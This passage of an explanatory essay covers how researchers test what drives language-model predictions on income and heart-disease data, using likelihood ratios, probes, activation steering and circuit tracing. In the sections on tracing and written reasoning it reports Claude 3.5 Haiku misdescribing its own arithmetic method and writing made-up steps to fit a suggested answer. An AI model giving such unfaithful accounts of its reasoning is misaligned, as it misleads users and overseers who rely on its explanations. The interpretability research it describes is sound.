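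Each easy sign is equally likely under expert knowledge and dataset recall, so no number of them could distinguish those explanations. Together, the eight easy signs count slightly against the stereotype explanation, with a likelihood ratio of 0.66/0.43, or about 1.5. If they amount to only four separate guesses, the ratio falls to about 1.2.

The chest-pain result is informative because the probability of recall would have risen to 88% if the model had followed the dataset.

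The explanations needn't start with equal probabilities. Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recite the opening rows of the income data but no random rows, so for that model we might give memorised rows a low probability as an explanation from the start. More than one explanation can also be true. For example, a model could follow medical writing for chest pain and a stereotype for age.

Capital losses would be a useful test for income, since they sound bad but are associated with higher incomes in the data. PRISM's only attribution for a capital loss was zero, which doesn't strongly support any of the explanations.

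In this calculation, "expert knowledge" means only that the model learned the pattern from reliable writing about the subject. The weights in either the adder or the matcher could have come from a cardiology textbook, so even a 99% probability of expert knowledge wouldn't show which procedure the model uses.

### Reading information from inside the network

To find out which procedure a model uses, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way from the prompt to the answer. Unlike the adder, the matcher has a stored patient, and if researchers found and erased it, the matcher's predictions would go wrong for every feature at once.

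A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. Zhan and colleagues used 8,126 labelled records to train a probe on Qwen3-8B's final-layer activations to predict death. Its average AUC was 0.868, only slightly above the 0.858 for the model's own answers, so the probe found little information about risk that wasn't already reflected in those answers.

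The probe also did not detectably outperform a conventional classifier that used a separate model's numerical summary of each record, and it beat a classifier based on word counts by only 0.025. The discharge summaries themselves contain a lot of information about the patient's risk, and a probe can detect this information in the activations even if the model never combines it into a risk estimate.

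In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) searched for diagnoses in the activations of 11 open models. They used hospital notes that professional coders had sorted into 17 broad groups, such as circulatory and respiratory diseases. A second network split the activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

In the Qwen models, the best single component for each group of diseases identified notes from that group with an average AUC of 0.80 to 0.92, depending on the model. The components seemed to respond to more than disease names, since only two or three of the ten best for each group were active when the input was just the name of a diagnosis. Almost none of the ten were active on text about geography, sports or food.

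### Changing the activations

Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked each model to choose the right disease group from 17 options. They then added the direction for the correct group to the activations and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

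In Qwen3-8B-Base, adding the correct direction raised the probability from 0.376 to about 0.445, and subtracting it lowered the probability. Random directions of the same strength had much less effect. This is good evidence that the model's later layers respond to the concept.

The effects were much smaller in the Gemma models. For two versions of Gemma-3-27B, the rise was less than 0.002, and its 95% interval included zero. In one of these versions and in a small medical model, the correct direction did no better than random ones. The paper concludes that all 11 models causally use the concepts, but its results support this much more strongly for some models than for others.

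In Qwen3-8B-Base, researchers could read the disease group with a probe about equally well throughout the network, but changing it moved the model's answer more than ten times as much at some depths as at others. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the information at that depth.

In a more realistic test, three models wrote their own diagnoses while the researchers strengthened the correct concept. This produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, while strengthening a wrong concept made the diagnoses worse. But a concept as broad as "circulatory disease" tells us little about how a model gets from blood pressure and chest pain to a probability of heart disease. To study that, researchers would need to find a more specific representation, such as one of narrowed arteries, and check whether suppressing it weakened the effects of blood pressure and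 chest pain on the prediction.

### Tracing the steps

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes a way to follow a model's computation through several steps. The researchers replace parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret, then trace how these components influence one another and the answer. The replacement only approximates the original model, so they need to check the traced steps by changing activations in the original.

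Anthropic used this method on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication.

The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, but components that represent it were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, a symptom of another possible diagnosis, gallbladder and bile-duct disease. The model had evidently used an unstated diagnosis to choose its question, which attributions for the woman's symptoms couldn't have shown.

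The example was deliberately simple, with textbook symptoms. A case closer to heart disease gave a less clear result. For a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model chose to ask about chest pain. Components for heart failure and blocked coronary arteries were both active, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing how likely chest pain would be with each condition. They also say that their published examples are cases where the method worked, and that it often fails to explain an answer.

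The same project found that a model can get the right answer by an unexpected method. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the sum and separately worked out its last digit, then combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Someone who tested only its answers would have found that they matched the school method perfectly.

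Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a tool for finding concepts that a model might put into words but hasn't. For each word or piece of a word, the tool finds the direction in the model's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word or piece, now or later. The tool can reveal intermediate conclusions that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers can also swap two of these concepts to see whether the answer changes.

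The model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences when these representations were suppressed, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. Most of its processing happened outside these representations, so a familiar association, such as the one between degrees and income, might affect a prediction without this tool detecting it. The tool's basic version also covers only single-token concepts, which could exclude many medical terms.

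None of these studies traced a prediction for a row of the income or heart-disease data. They show that models can use intermediate concepts in diagnosis, but not that models do so when estimating a probability from a table.

### Can written reasoning fill the gap?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can affect the answer, because the model continues from it. But it may leave out what matters most. In the football example, the model's explanation listed home advantage, injuries on both sides and Manchester City's mixed record against Tottenham, then gave 0.65 without showing how much any of them counted.

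Written reasoning can also be misleading. When Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a maths problem it couldn't work out, along with a suggested answer, the model worked backwards from that answer and wrote intermediate steps to fit. On an easier problem, the written steps matched the internal computation. A reader couldn't have told from the style which steps were made up.

Reasoning in writing doesn't always improve a model's answer. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) found that written reasoning lowered accuracy on clinical text, with larger drops for weaker models. The failures were associated with longer reasoning and a weaker connection to clinical concepts. Newer models may do better.

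Researchers can edit a model's written steps to test whether they affect its answer. If the model writes that high blood pressure raises the risk of heart disease, they could change "raises" to "lowers" and let the model continue. If the final probability doesn't change, the sentence probably had little effect on it. If it does change, the answer depends on what the model has written, but the text may still omit other influences.

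### Knowing that married people earn more

A model may learn and use a real pattern without treating it as causal. PRISM's attribution for being divorced instead of married was −0.47. If this applied to the typical income row, the probability of a high income would be 0.35 for a married person and 0.26 for an otherwise identical divorced person.

This compares two people. It doesn't say what would happen to the married person after a divorce, which depends on why married people earn more:

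| Reason for the gap | Married person | Similar divorced person | Married person after a divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage raises earnings | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| People with good prospects are more likely to marry and stay married | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Both reasons, equally | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The attribution depends only on the first two probabilities, so it would be −0.47 in every row. To find out which reason the model's answers reflect, researchers would have to ask the model about the divorce itself and specify that the person keeps the same job and hours.

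Two models can agree on an association without either having learned its cause. Chaudhary and colleagues overlook this when they describe marital status and capital gains as "fundamental causal signals" that their language model has captured. Their evidence is that both features were also important to the tree model, but that model learned from a table that describes each person once, with no information about what happened to people after they married or divorced.

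Agreement with a known pattern doesn't show whether a model would recommend acting on it. A model could predict a lower income for a divorced person and still advise an employer to ignore marital status when setting pay. Researchers could test this by asking the model to set salaries for job candidates who differ only in marital status and comparing those salaries with its predictions of what the candidates actually earn.
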